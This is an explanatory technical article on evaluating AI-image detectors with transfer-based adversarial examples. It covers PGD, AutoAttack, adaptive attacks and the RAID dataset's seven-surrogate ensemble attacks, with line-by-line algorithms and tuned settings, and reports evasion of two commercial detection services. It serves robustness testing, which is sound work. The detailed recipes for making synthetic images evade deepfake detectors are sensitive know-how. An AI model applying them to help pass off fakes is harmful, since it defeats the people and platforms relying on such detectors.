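# Transfer-based adversarial examples as a quick test of detector robustness, and when the result can be trusted

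## Detectors, adversarial examples and worst-case robustness

A detector is a model that scores inputs for membership in a class its operator wants to catch, and flags those whose score passes a threshold. An attacker can evade it by altering an input slightly until the score falls below that threshold. A detector's worst-case robustness is its performance under the most damaging alteration of a given size. Measuring it properly means attacking the detector directly, which requires access to the model, skill and computing time. A transfer test is an easier substitute in which the tester runs the detector on inputs that someone has already altered to evade other detectors.

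### Scores and thresholds

A detector is a function f that maps an input x to a number f(x), usually between 0 and 1, together with a threshold τ. It flags x if f(x) ≥ τ and passes it otherwise. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), which presents a public dataset of ready-made attacks, uses this form for detectors of AI-generated images, where f(x) is the probability that a generator produced the image. Wang and colleagues published a much-studied detector of this kind in 2020, an ordinary image classifier. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) reports that the classifier was trained on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from a single generator, and that it also detected fakes from ten generators not used in training.

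Other detectors protect a second model by estimating the probability that someone has altered an input to fool it. Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten such detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Detectors of harmful text have the same form, and spam filters are the oldest familiar example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first evasions of linear spam filters to 2004, about nine years before researchers found comparable attacks on deep neural networks.

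The operator chooses τ based on how many false alarms are acceptable. Carlini and Farid set it so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of real images, and they considered even that rate high because synthetic images make up a small share of the images in circulation.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Carlini and Farid open with the Twitter profile of Andrew Walz, a fictitious congressional candidate whose account Twitter had verified. A 17-year-old student had invented him and taken his face from a website of synthetic portraits. The detector of Wang and colleagues rated the portrait 87% fake. After Carlini and Farid added a perturbation too faint to see, it rated the portrait 99% real.

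*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of a "slight" change, which is one that keeps the altered input within a chosen distance ε, the budget, of the original. For images, the common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, called the ℓ∞ norm. Most image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most 16 levels. Some attacks instead measure distance by the number of pixels changed. Carlini and Farid flipped only the lowest-order bit, a change of one level, in 1% of the pixels, and half of the fake images then passed as real.

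Such a budget is based on the assumption that the change doesn't alter the image's true class. A synthetic face with a little noise added is still synthetic. But a change within the budget can still be visible. Eddoubi and colleagues compared their attacked images with the originals using SSIM, a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The average was 0.85 at a budget of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, so they decline to call their perturbations imperceptible.

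Text has no natural perturbation bound ε, because words are discrete, as NIST points out, and an altered message must keep its meaning for the attack to serve its purpose. Most of the mathematics below therefore comes from work on images.

### Worst-case robustness as a minimum

Suppose x is an AI-generated image. The attacker wants the lowest score within reach, so the quantity of interest is

m(x) = min f(x + δ), taken over every change δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

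If m(x) is still at or above τ, no permitted change gets the image past the detector. For a real image that an attacker wants flagged, the maximum over permitted changes matters instead. Carlini and colleagues cover both cases with a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. The worst-case loss is the average, over inputs, of the largest L that any permitted change can produce.

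Random trials are a bad way to look for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. Exhaustive search is also infeasible, because an image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, and at a budget of 16/255 each can take up to 33 settings. The number of permitted versions of one image can therefore have nearly 300,000 digits.

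Evaluators therefore run an attack, an algorithm that searches for a damaging δ, and report the worst result it finds. The detector's true worst-case performance can only be equal to or lower than that result. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that average loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of ordinary risk, whereas adversarial risk measured with any particular attack is biased downwards. Evaluators cannot tell from a good score alone whether the detector is strong or the attack is weak.

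### Projected gradient descent

The standard search algorithm is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. PGD repeats one update:

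xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, ∇ₓL is the gradient, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, for each pixel value. The projection Π brings any value outside the budget back within it. The method is called "descent" because it minimizes the negative of the loss, which is the same as maximizing the loss. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

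Eddoubi and colleagues run PGD for ten steps, with α = 0.03 when ε = 16/255 (about 0.063 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1). The table shows how the third step of such a run changes three invented pixel values.

| Pixel value | Original | Change so far | Gradient | Change after the step | Change after clipping | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | −0.060 | −0.002 | −0.090 | −0.063 | 0.437 |
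| B | 0.500 | 0.000 | +0.400 | +0.030 | +0.030 | 0.530 |
| C | 0.980 | +0.020 | +0.010 | +0.050 | +0.020 | 1.000 |

Pixel A's gradient is two hundred times smaller than pixel B's, but both pixels move by 0.03 because the update uses only the gradient's sign. The step pushes A's total perturbation over the budget, so the projection brings it back to −0.063. Pixel C's perturbation stays within the budget but would raise the pixel's value above 1, which is white, so a second clip sets the value to 1.

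These small changes matter because there are so many of them and they all push the loss in the same direction. For a fake image, a common choice of loss is −ln f(x), which is 0.14 when the detector gives a score of 0.87. Suppose the gradient averages 0.0005 in size across the 196,608 values. One step then adds roughly 0.03 × 196,608 × 0.0005, or 2.9, to the loss, and the score falls to about 0.05. With random signs, the contributions would nearly cancel and the loss would typically change by less than 0.01. Real detectors are not linear, so this arithmetic is only a first approximation, but it shows how random noise can barely affect a detector's score while a computed perturbation of the same size changes it greatly.

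PGD is not guaranteed to find the true minimum. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running it from 100,000 random points around each of several images from two small standard datasets. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture from this that no other attack using only gradients will do much better, but they concede that isolated worse points may exist.

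### What the attacker has access to

PGD uses gradients, and computing them requires access to the model. An attack with full access to the target's parameters and gradients is a white-box attack; NIST's definition adds knowledge of the training data and the architecture. Few real attackers have this much access, but evaluators assume it because they want to find the worst case. The most demanding evaluations use adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs for the specific defence being tested.

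With query-only access, the attacker can submit inputs and read the replies. If the replies include scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient without seeing the model. One method that Uesato and colleagues use adds a random pattern of small positive and negative changes to one copy of the image, subtracts it from another, and compares the two scores. Averaging over many patterns gives a usable direction for changing the image. If the reply only says whether the input was flagged, the attacker can still search along the boundary between flagged and unflagged inputs. NIST reports that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

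A transfer attack needs neither gradients nor outputs from the target. The attacker computes adversarial examples on a surrogate, a model the attacker can access, and applies them unchanged to the target. Carlini and Farid trained their own surrogate on a million images, using a simpler procedure than Wang and colleagues had used for the target detector. The surrogate made about three times as many errors as the target, but perturbations computed on it still fooled the target.

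Papers often use "black-box" for both query attacks and transfer attacks, so the label alone doesn't show whether the attacker queried the target. Carlini and colleagues observe that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse. The implication holds because an attacker with full access can also run any black-box attack.

### AUROC and attack success rate

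Eddoubi and colleagues score detectors under attack by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUC). This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake image a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC needs no threshold, so it suits comparisons of detectors whose thresholds nobody has calibrated for the test images. But it does not give the share of fakes that would get through at the threshold an operator uses.

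If a detector scores two fake images 0.9 and 0.7 and two real images 0.4 and 0.2, its AUROC is 1, because the fake scores higher in all four fake–real pairs. If an attack lowers the fakes' scores to 0.3 and 0.1, only one pair (0.3 against 0.2) is still in the right order, and the AUROC falls to 0.25. If the real images are also attacked, raising their scores to 0.8 and 0.6, no pair is in the right order and the AUROC is 0.

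A successful attack makes a detector rank fakes below real images, which pushes its AUROC below 0.5, the level of random guessing. Eddoubi and colleagues perturb both real and fake images, which shifts the two sets of scores in opposite directions, and many of their results are far below 0.5. Attacking only the fakes can also reverse the ranking. Carlini and Farid did this in their main experiments and reduced the AUROC of the Wang detector from 0.95 to 0.0005 with white-box access, and to 0.22 with the surrogate just described. The operator could not fix the problem by reversing every verdict, because the detector would then misclassify the images that nobody had attacked.

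Eddoubi and colleagues also report an attack success rate (ASR), which they define as the percentage fall in AUROC from clean to attacked images:

ASR = 100 × (clean AUROC − attacked AUROC) / clean AUROC

They retrained the Wang detector on their own image collection and then attacked it, at a budget of 16/255, with perturbations computed on six other detectors. Its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.26. The fall is 0.73, and 0.73 divided by 0.99 gives an ASR of about 74%. (The paper prints 73.5%; the rounded AUROCs give 73.7%.)

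That 74% is the drop in AUROC as a share of its starting value, not the share of attacked images that got through. A detector whose AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the level of guessing, has an ASR of only 49%, so at 74% its ranking is mostly reversed. A detector that starts at 0.70 reaches guessing at an ASR of 29%. The rate can also be negative, and it was −4.5% for one detector whose AUROC rose slightly on images built to fool another. In Eddoubi and colleagues' control experiment, Gaussian noise clipped to the same budgets produced ASRs of 10 to 16%, compared with 65 to 87% for computed perturbations.

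Other papers count differently. Carlini and Farid report that an attack flipping the lowest bit in 2% of pixels succeeded on 71.3% of images, meaning that 71.3% of the fakes fell on the wrong side of a fixed threshold. Carlini and Wagner also count fooled inputs, and they report the average size of the change each one needed. Carlini and Farid's 71.3% and a 74% from RAID measure different things, and nobody can convert one into the other without the underlying scores. Success rates from different papers can be compared only after checking how each paper defines them.

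The retrained Wang detector's AUROC of 0.26 came from a transfer attack. When Eddoubi and colleagues attacked the same detector directly at the same budget, its AUROC fell to 0.00. The transfer attack correctly showed that the detector is not robust, but it understated how badly the detector fails. Uesato and colleagues warn that the outcome of a transfer attack depends heavily on how similar the surrogate is to the target. A tester who uses a ready-made set of attacks cannot control that similarity, so the resulting score may not be a good substitute for the minimum over every change the budget allows.

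## What a full attack suite costs and what a transfer test saves

A transfer test may miss a detector's true minimum score, so the case for accepting its result depends on how much compute a better test needs. For image classifiers, the standard test is AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* as the minimal test for any new defence. AutoAttack can take more than 10,000 passes through the model for a single image, while testing a ready-made adversarial example takes one.

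### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning, because PGD with a badly chosen step size can stall and make a weak model look robust. Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step of twice the budget. It halves the step whenever progress slows and resumes from the best image found so far. AutoAttack runs APGD twice and then adds two attacks of other kinds:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss (the −ln f(x) used earlier for a fake image), for 100 steps.
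2. APGD with a different loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, also for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, which alters random squares of the image and keeps the alterations that raise the loss. It makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models without random components and measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. For all but one model, it was lower than the inventors had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 percentage points lower. Croce and Hein measured 0% for one defence with a published figure of 64%.

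Compute can be measured in passes, where one pass is one forward run of the model on one image. A gradient step also needs a backward run, which takes roughly twice as much compute, so each gradient step counts as three passes. The first attack then needs 300 passes and the second 2,700. FAB needs at least another 2,700, since Croce and Hein describe APGD as the fastest of the attacks, and Square Attack needs up to 5,000. The full suite therefore needs at least 10,700 passes for an image on which all four attacks fail.

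Many images need fewer runs, because AutoAttack drops an image as soon as one attack succeeds. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured the average on three robust models, counting each forward or backward run as one. The full suite took about 5,700 to 8,100 runs per image. The first two attacks took only 1,300 to 1,700 and found nearly all the adversarial examples. On a fourth model, whose defence makes its gradients useless, Square Attack raised the share of images that fooled the model from 76% to 87%, so a tester who doesn't know the model well can't safely leave that attack out. A fragile detector would take far fewer runs to test than any of these models, because the first attack would succeed on most images and few would go on to the rest.

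### Why AutoAttack does not run unchanged on most detectors

Most detectors have two classes, such as fake and real, and AutoAttack's second attack needs at least four. The reason is its loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). A logit is the raw score that a network gives a class before converting its scores to probabilities. Let a be the logit of the correct class, b the highest logit of any other class, and s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ the four highest logits in descending order. The basic loss is

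DLR = −(a − b) / (s₁ − s₃)

and the version in AutoAttack, which pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class with logit t, is

targeted DLR = −(a − t) / (s₁ − (s₃ + s₄)/2).

With two classes there is no s₃ or s₄, so neither formula is defined. Replacing s₃ with s₂ doesn't help, because every correctly classified image has a = s₁ and b = s₂. The loss would be −1 for all of them, leaving the attack no gradient to follow.

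Croce and Hein introduced the ratio to avoid a weakness of cross-entropy. Suppose a three-class model gives logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes neither the model's decisions nor the DLR. But it brings the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1, so the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes exactly zero and PGD has no direction to move in.

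A single attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. One model that Croce and Hein tested had a clean accuracy of 81.3% and still scored 79.7% after 100 steps of APGD with cross-entropy, but the full suite lowered its accuracy to 40.2%. A tester who removed the undefined loss and relied on the cross-entropy attack alone could overestimate a detector's robustness in the same way.

A simple repair is to maximize b − a directly. For a two-class detector, this means attacking the raw score before the network converts it to a probability. Croce and Hein found this loss comparable to the DLR overall, though up to 21 percentage points worse on individual models. The tester could also keep Square Attack and FAB, with FAB targeting one wrong class instead of nine. This would be a sound test, but the tester would have to understand the problem to know to build it.

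### The labour of adaptive attacks

Even a repaired suite is a general-purpose test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the defences' inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on their own work, but the team still got past all thirteen and substantially reduced the accuracy the inventors had claimed.

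They attacked each of the thirteen defences by hand. They read its paper and source code, wrote down hypotheses about why it might fail, built a loss to exploit the suspected weakness and chose an algorithm to optimize it. When an attempt failed, they used what they had learned to revise the attack. Their final attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those by the defences' inventors, so most of the work was finding out which simple attack would succeed. No single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

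One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs survive, so the gradient becomes useless for guiding an attack. Croce and Hein also tested this defence, and AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy from the originally reported 52.4% to 18.5%, mainly through Square Attack. When they doubled Square Attack's query limit and gave it ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. AutoAttack had shown that the defence was weaker than reported, but its estimate of robust accuracy was still more than twice what the longer search found.

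For defences that detect adversarial inputs, Tramèr and colleagues often used a method called a feature adversary. The attacker picks an ordinary image from another class and alters the attacked image until an inner layer of the network produces nearly the same output for both. The attacker must again study the particular defence to choose the layer and the image.

### Making the attack once

A ready-made set spares its users this work because someone else has already computed the attack. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) built such a set, *ImageNet-Patch*, for ordinary image classifiers, and three of them later worked on RAID. The set uses adversarial patches, small blocks of pixels that push a classifier towards a chosen answer, such as "banana", when pasted into a picture. A patch can change pixels by any amount, but it covers only a small part of the image.

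Pintor and colleagues made ten patches of 50 by 50 pixels. They optimized each one against three networks at once for 5,000 rounds on 20 training images, or 300,000 gradient computations per patch. They then pasted each patch, randomly shifted and rotated, onto 5,000 images to produce 50,000 test images. Testing a new classifier then required only running it on these images, which they did for 127 models.

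The patches transferred unevenly. Accuracy fell from 56% to 11% on AlexNet, one of the three networks used to make the patches, and from 70% to 47% on GoogLeNet, which was not used to make them. On three models trained to resist adversarial examples, accuracy fell by about 13 to 16 points, but the patches produced the intended wrong answer less than 1% of the time.

Pintor and colleagues call the method "approximate yet faster" and recommend it as a preliminary evaluation to pick out the most promising defences. They concede that attacking the target directly is more accurate. RAID applies the same idea to detectors of AI-generated images, with perturbations that cover the whole picture.

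### Counting passes and hours

The table gives the number of passes through the detector needed to test one image. The AutoAttack rows use its standard settings for classifiers with at least ten classes. That suite would not run on a two-class detector, so the rows show only the scale of a full evaluation.

| Test | Calculation | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made adversarial example | 1 | 1 |
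| 10-step PGD, then scoring the result | 10 × 3 + 1 | 31 |
| First attack in AutoAttack | 100 × 3 | 300 |
| First two attacks in AutoAttack | 300 + 9 × 300 | 3,000 |
| All of AutoAttack, on an image that survives | 3,000 + at least 2,700 + 5,000 | at least 10,700 |

The full suite takes thousands of times as much computation as a ready-made set, and ten steps of PGD take about 30 times as much. In hours, though, the saving over PGD may be small. Eddoubi and colleagues report that their attack on the seven detectors used to make RAID took 8 hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). That is about 70 minutes per detector, so a direct ten-step attack on one new detector of average size, over the same number of images, should take about an hour. Testing one detector on the finished images takes less than 1 hour.

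To build RAID, Eddoubi and colleagues first retrained four of the seven detectors, which took up to 18 hours each on four A100s, or as much as 288 GPU-hours in all. Users of the set don't have to repeat this work. A laboratory with only one detector to test would need far more compute to build a set like RAID than to attack the detector. The saving comes from many people using a set that somebody else has built.

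### When the tester has the weights

Anyone who has a detector's weights may therefore have little reason to use other people's adversarial examples. They can run a white-box attack on the detector itself, and ten steps are often enough. When Eddoubi and colleagues attacked each of their seven detectors directly, with ten steps at a budget of 16/255, none kept an AUROC above 0.05.

The additional work can be small too. The code that Eddoubi and colleagues published has one script that scores a detector on the saved images and another that attacks whichever models the user names, with options for the budget, number of steps and step size. The attack script needs gradients through every part of the detector, including image preprocessing, and some detectors have parts that don't provide them. If the detector does, a tester could attack a sample of 200 images in 6,200 passes, fewer than the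 24,000 needed to run the detector once over all of RAID's images at one budget.

The longer direct attacks are also getting faster. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) timed several attacks on a robust image classifier. APGD with cross-entropy took 272 seconds on one H100 GPU and left the classifier with 70.3% accuracy. The targeted version took 1,938 seconds and left it with 67.3%. The paper's own method, which first pushes images away from the tenth most likely class and then switches to the DLR loss, took 275 seconds and left it with 67.4%. Like AutoAttack, however, this method is limited on a two-class detector, which has no tenth class and no DLR loss.

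The best reply to this view is that direct attacks take expertise to run correctly. A direct attack can fail without warning, as the cross-entropy attack did on the model it left with 79.7% accuracy. Croce and Hein found that even evaluators who tried to follow published guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. A ready-made example doesn't depend on the target's gradients, so a detector with useless gradients can still fail on it. The user also doesn't have to choose a step size or loss, and tests every detector on the same images.

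A transfer test is worth running alongside a direct attack because if the ready-made images do more damage at the same budget, the direct attack has gone wrong. When the tester has the weights and the detector supplies gradients, a transfer test saves too little computing time to justify leaving out the direct attack.

### When the tester has no access

A customer, journalist or outside researcher usually doesn't have the detector's weights, because many commercial detectors run on the vendor's servers and return only a score for each uploaded image. A query attack is still possible, but at Square Attack's limit of 5,000 queries per image, testing 50 images could take 250,000 uploads. Recent query attacks that need under 1,000 queries per image would still take up to 50,000 uploads, compared with 50 for a transfer test.

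Eddoubi and colleagues tried this on two commercial services, Sightengine and HIVE. They submitted 50 real images and 50 AI-generated ones, the latter both with and without RAID's perturbations. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as "fake". Both services classified all the real images correctly.

| Service | Accuracy on original fakes | Accuracy on attacked fakes | Mean score, original | Mean score, attacked |
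|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightengine | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| HIVE | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Sightengine went from catching 33 of the 50 fakes to catching none. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the drop. With no detections in 50 trials, the 95% upper limit on its true detection rate for such images is about 6%.

HIVE's result is much less certain. Its correct verdicts fell from 30 to 22, but the published totals don't show how many verdicts changed in each direction. If eight changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about once in 128 tries. If fourteen changed from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, it would occur about once in nine.

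Eddoubi and colleagues call these results preliminary. They tested the open detectors with random noise of the same size but report no such test for the two services, so some of the loss may come from ordinary image degradation. Both services also missed at least a third of the unattacked fakes at a threshold of 0.5, which a paying customer might not use.

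## How a transferable test set is made

The two services received attacked images from RAID, which holds 216,000 of them. To make the set, Eddoubi and colleagues collected real and AI-generated pictures, chose seven detectors as surrogates, and computed perturbations that raise their average loss. Design choices can greatly affect how often the images fool other detectors. At the smallest budget, one detector's ASR is 54% with one attack algorithm and 94% with another.

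RAID is also the name of an unrelated benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, which Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) published a year earlier. It includes over 6 million generated texts and 11 adversarial attacks. A text detector's "RAID score" comes from that benchmark.

### The source images

The images are made the same way as those in D³, an earlier dataset of 11.5 million images. D³ pairs real images from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, with images generated by using each caption as a prompt for four open-source generators: Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and XL, and DeepFloyd IF. Each generated image has the same file format and compression strength as its real counterpart, so that a detector can't tell the two classes apart by their compression traces alone.

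Eddoubi and colleagues repeated the procedure with 4,800 new real images, which gave them 19,200 fakes and 24,000 pictures in all. They cropped the central 256 by 256 pixels of each picture instead of shrinking it, because shrinking smooths away the fine pixel patterns that detectors rely on. Fakes outnumber real images four to one, so a detector that labelled every image fake would be 80% accurate, but AUROC doesn't depend on this ratio.

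All four generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. To see whether the choice of generators matters, Eddoubi and colleagues attacked images from 11 other text-to-image models. They used a leave-one-out attack, which targets every detector in the pool except the one being tested. At a budget of 16/255, the ASR for six of the seven detectors stayed within about 7 percentage points of its value on the original four generators. For the seventh, it fell from 54.7% to 39.8%. The attack method therefore seems to work on many kinds of fake, although these runs computed new perturbations rather than using the finished set.

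### Seven surrogates, four of them retrained

Four of the surrogates are convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in the pixels. The Wang detector is a standard network of this type, and the Corvi detector is a modified version whose first layer keeps the image at full resolution. The Cavia detector scores patches of 9 by 9 pixels and averages the scores. The fourth is a version of DRCT, a method that trains a detector using pictures reconstructed by a diffusion model.

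The Ojha detector, the Koutlis detector and a second version of DRCT all use CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions. The Ojha detector adds a linear classifier to CLIP's output, and the Koutlis detector also uses CLIP's intermediate layers.

Most of the published detectors did badly on the clean images, so Eddoubi and colleagues retrained four of them on D³.

| Detector | AUROC as published | AUROC after retraining |
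|---|---|---|
| Wang | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Cavia | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Ojha | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Corvi | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| DRCT (ConvNeXt, a convolutional network) | 0.94 | not retrained |
| Koutlis | 0.88 | not retrained |
| DRCT (CLIP) | 0.73 | not retrained |

The published Wang and Cavia detectors ranked the images slightly worse than chance. A perturbation that fools such a detector is little help in fooling a working one, so these two were useless as surrogates until they were retrained.

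Eddoubi and colleagues did not retrain the last three detectors on D³, partly because their scores were acceptable and partly to keep the training data varied. If all seven had been trained on D³, the perturbations might have exploited peculiarities of that dataset. Clean performance was not the only criterion, since the published Corvi detector, which they did retrain, scored higher than two of the three they left unchanged. The pool also excludes detectors that aren't fully differentiable, because PGD can't attack them.

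### Averaging the loss

For M surrogates f₁, …, f_M, the attack looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximize (1/M) · Σ L(fₘ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all the surrogates and L is the cross-entropy loss. M is 7 for the released set and 6 in a leave-one-out test.

Perturbations computed on a single surrogate transfer to too few detectors. At 8/255, perturbations computed on the Corvi detector alone had an ASR of 99.1% on the Wang detector, 4.9% on the Ojha detector and −2.2% on the CLIP version of DRCT. Whichever of the seven detectors was the only surrogate, the ASR was 3.3% or less on at least one other detector. When Eddoubi and colleagues averaged the loss over six surrogates, the lowest ASR on the held-out detector was 48.3%.

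Averaging also has a cost. The six surrogates for the Wang detector include the Corvi detector, yet the averaged attack had an ASR of only 53.8% on the Wang detector, compared with 99.1% for the Corvi detector alone. The form of the loss suggests one reason. Write a detector's score as f = σ(z), where σ converts its raw score z to a probability. For a fake image, the gradient of the loss is

∇ₓL = −(1 − f) · ∇ₓz.

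If a detector gives the fake a score of 0.99, its raw-score gradient therefore has a weight of 0.01. Once the attack lowers that score to 0.05, the weight rises to 0.95. Unless the raw-score gradients differ enough in size to offset this, surrogates that the attack has already fooled dominate the average, and a confident detector such as Corvi has little influence at the start.

### The algorithm line by line

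The attack is the PGD update described earlier, with an averaged gradient in place of a single one:

1. Crop the picture to 256 by 256 pixels.
2. Set the perturbation δ to zero.
3. Pass x + δ through each surrogate's own preprocessing, compute the gradient of that surrogate's loss with respect to δ, and average the gradients over the surrogates. Call the result g.
4. Add α · sign(g) to δ.
5. Clip every value of δ to the range from −ε to +ε.
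6. Clip x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
7. Repeat lines 3 to 6 until ten rounds are complete, then return x + δ.

Line 3 takes the average before line 4 takes the sign, so one surrogate with a large gradient can outweigh several with small ones. Suppose one surrogate has a gradient of +0.40 for some pixel value and the other six have −0.05 each. The sum is +0.10, so the attack raises the value, although lowering it would increase the loss of six of the seven surrogates.

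The preprocessing in line 3 also affects the perturbation. The Ojha, Koutlis and two DRCT detectors first crop the image to its central 224 by 224 pixels, so the perturbation in the discarded border, which is 23% of the image, depends only on the Wang, Corvi and Cavia detectors.

Starting from zero in line 2 makes little difference. Across three random starting points at 16/255, the standard deviation of the ASR was at most 1.4 points for any detector. Eddoubi and colleagues save the results as PNG files, which are lossless except that each value is rounded to one of 256 levels. This rounding changed the ASR by at most half a point on nine detectors outside the pool.

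### Step size and number of steps

Eddoubi and colleagues chose the settings by running leave-one-out attacks on 1,000 images and averaging the ASR over the seven detectors. With ten steps at a budget of 8/255, a step size of 0.01 gave an ASR of 64.8%, 0.03 gave 57.6%, and 0.05 gave 40.1%.

The largest step does badly because it is bigger than the budget, which is about 0.031. The first step moves almost every pixel value to the limit. If the sign of the gradient then changes, a change of +0.031 becomes −0.019. After that, each pixel value can only differ from the original by ±0.031 or ±0.019, except near black or white, so the attack can't make fine corrections. With a step of 0.01, it can move a pixel only a third of the way back to its original value.

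Small steps work less well at larger budgets. At 16/255, a step of 0.03 reached 78.7%, while 0.01 reached 69.8% and 0.05 reached 73.2%. At 32/255, ten steps of 0.01 can't reach the edge of the budget, because they cover at most 0.10 out of 0.125. Steps of 0.03 and 0.05 gave nearly the same result at that budget (86.8% and 87.5%), and Eddoubi and colleagues kept 0.03.

Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 30 tripled the computation but changed the ASR of the chosen settings by at most 4.6 points. Eddoubi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which long optimization overfitted the surrogates, so that the perturbation depended on details of those particular models and transferred less well. Their own results are better evidence that extra steps aren't worth the computation than that they reduce transfer.

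The seven detectors used to choose the step sizes are also the ones in the leave-one-out results, so those results may slightly overstate the attack's effectiveness. Detectors outside the pool were not used in the tuning.

Attacking all 24,000 pictures at three budgets (8/255, 16/255 and 32/255) gives 72,000 images, of which 57,600 are fake and 14,400 are real. Eddoubi and colleagues did this with three attack algorithms, for a total of 216,000 attacked images. They released each algorithm's images as a separate split, together with the unattacked originals.

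### Three attacks on the same detectors

The main split uses PGD, and all of Eddoubi and colleagues' results on detectors outside the pool come from it. The second uses APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack. The third uses the Common Weakness Attack (CWA). Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed CWA specifically for transfer from a group of surrogates in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*.

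CWA starts from an analogy with training. A network learns from a limited number of examples and must cope with new ones; a transferable perturbation is computed on a few surrogates and must work on new detectors. Let pᵢ be the point nearest the attacked image x where detector i's loss reaches a peak. Close to that peak, the loss at x falls short of the maximum by about

½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ),

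where the matrix Hᵢ describes how sharply the loss drops away from the peak. Chen and colleagues show that, if sharpness and distance are uncorrelated across detectors, the average of this expression without the ½ is at most

(average of ‖Hᵢ‖) × (average of ‖x − pᵢ‖²).

So the attacker should look for a point close to every detector's own peak where the losses are flat. Halving the sharpness halves the bound, and halving the distances cuts it to a quarter.

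Each round of CWA has two parts, one for each factor. The attack first takes a step backwards, lowering the surrogates' loss, and computes its next move from this worse position. This favours flat regions, where a small displacement changes the loss only slightly. It then takes a small step along each surrogate's gradient in turn and uses the total displacement as its direction. Chen and colleagues show that this approximately favours directions on which the surrogates' gradients agree. They also normalize the gradients, because a surrogate with a small gradient can have little influence on a plain average.

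The table shows the leave-one-out ASR, as a percentage, for three of the detectors and the mean over all seven. The three algorithms used the same number of steps and the same step sizes.

| Budget | Attack | Wang | Ojha | Cavia | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | PGD | 53.8 | 75.3 | 48.3 | 70.6 |
| 8/255 | APGD | 60.0 | 75.8 | 47.6 | 72.0 |
| 8/255 | CWA | 93.7 | 90.6 | 51.7 | 85.7 |
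| 16/255 | PGD | 73.5 | 86.5 | 54.7 | 81.7 |
| 16/255 | APGD | 77.7 | 87.0 | 53.7 | 83.2 |
| 16/255 | CWA | 95.0 | 87.5 | 59.9 | 89.6 |
| 32/255 | PGD | 95.8 | 88.9 | 61.5 | 88.7 |
| 32/255 | APGD | 97.0 | 89.7 | 64.3 | 89.9 |
| 32/255 | CWA | 96.3 | 70.9 | 74.1 | 89.5 |

APGD barely improves on PGD, perhaps because ten steps give it little time to adjust. At 8/255, CWA's average is 15 points better than PGD's. CWA needs two gradients from every surrogate per round where PGD needs one, but this extra computation is unlikely to explain the gap, since tripling PGD's steps moved its average by less than 5 points.

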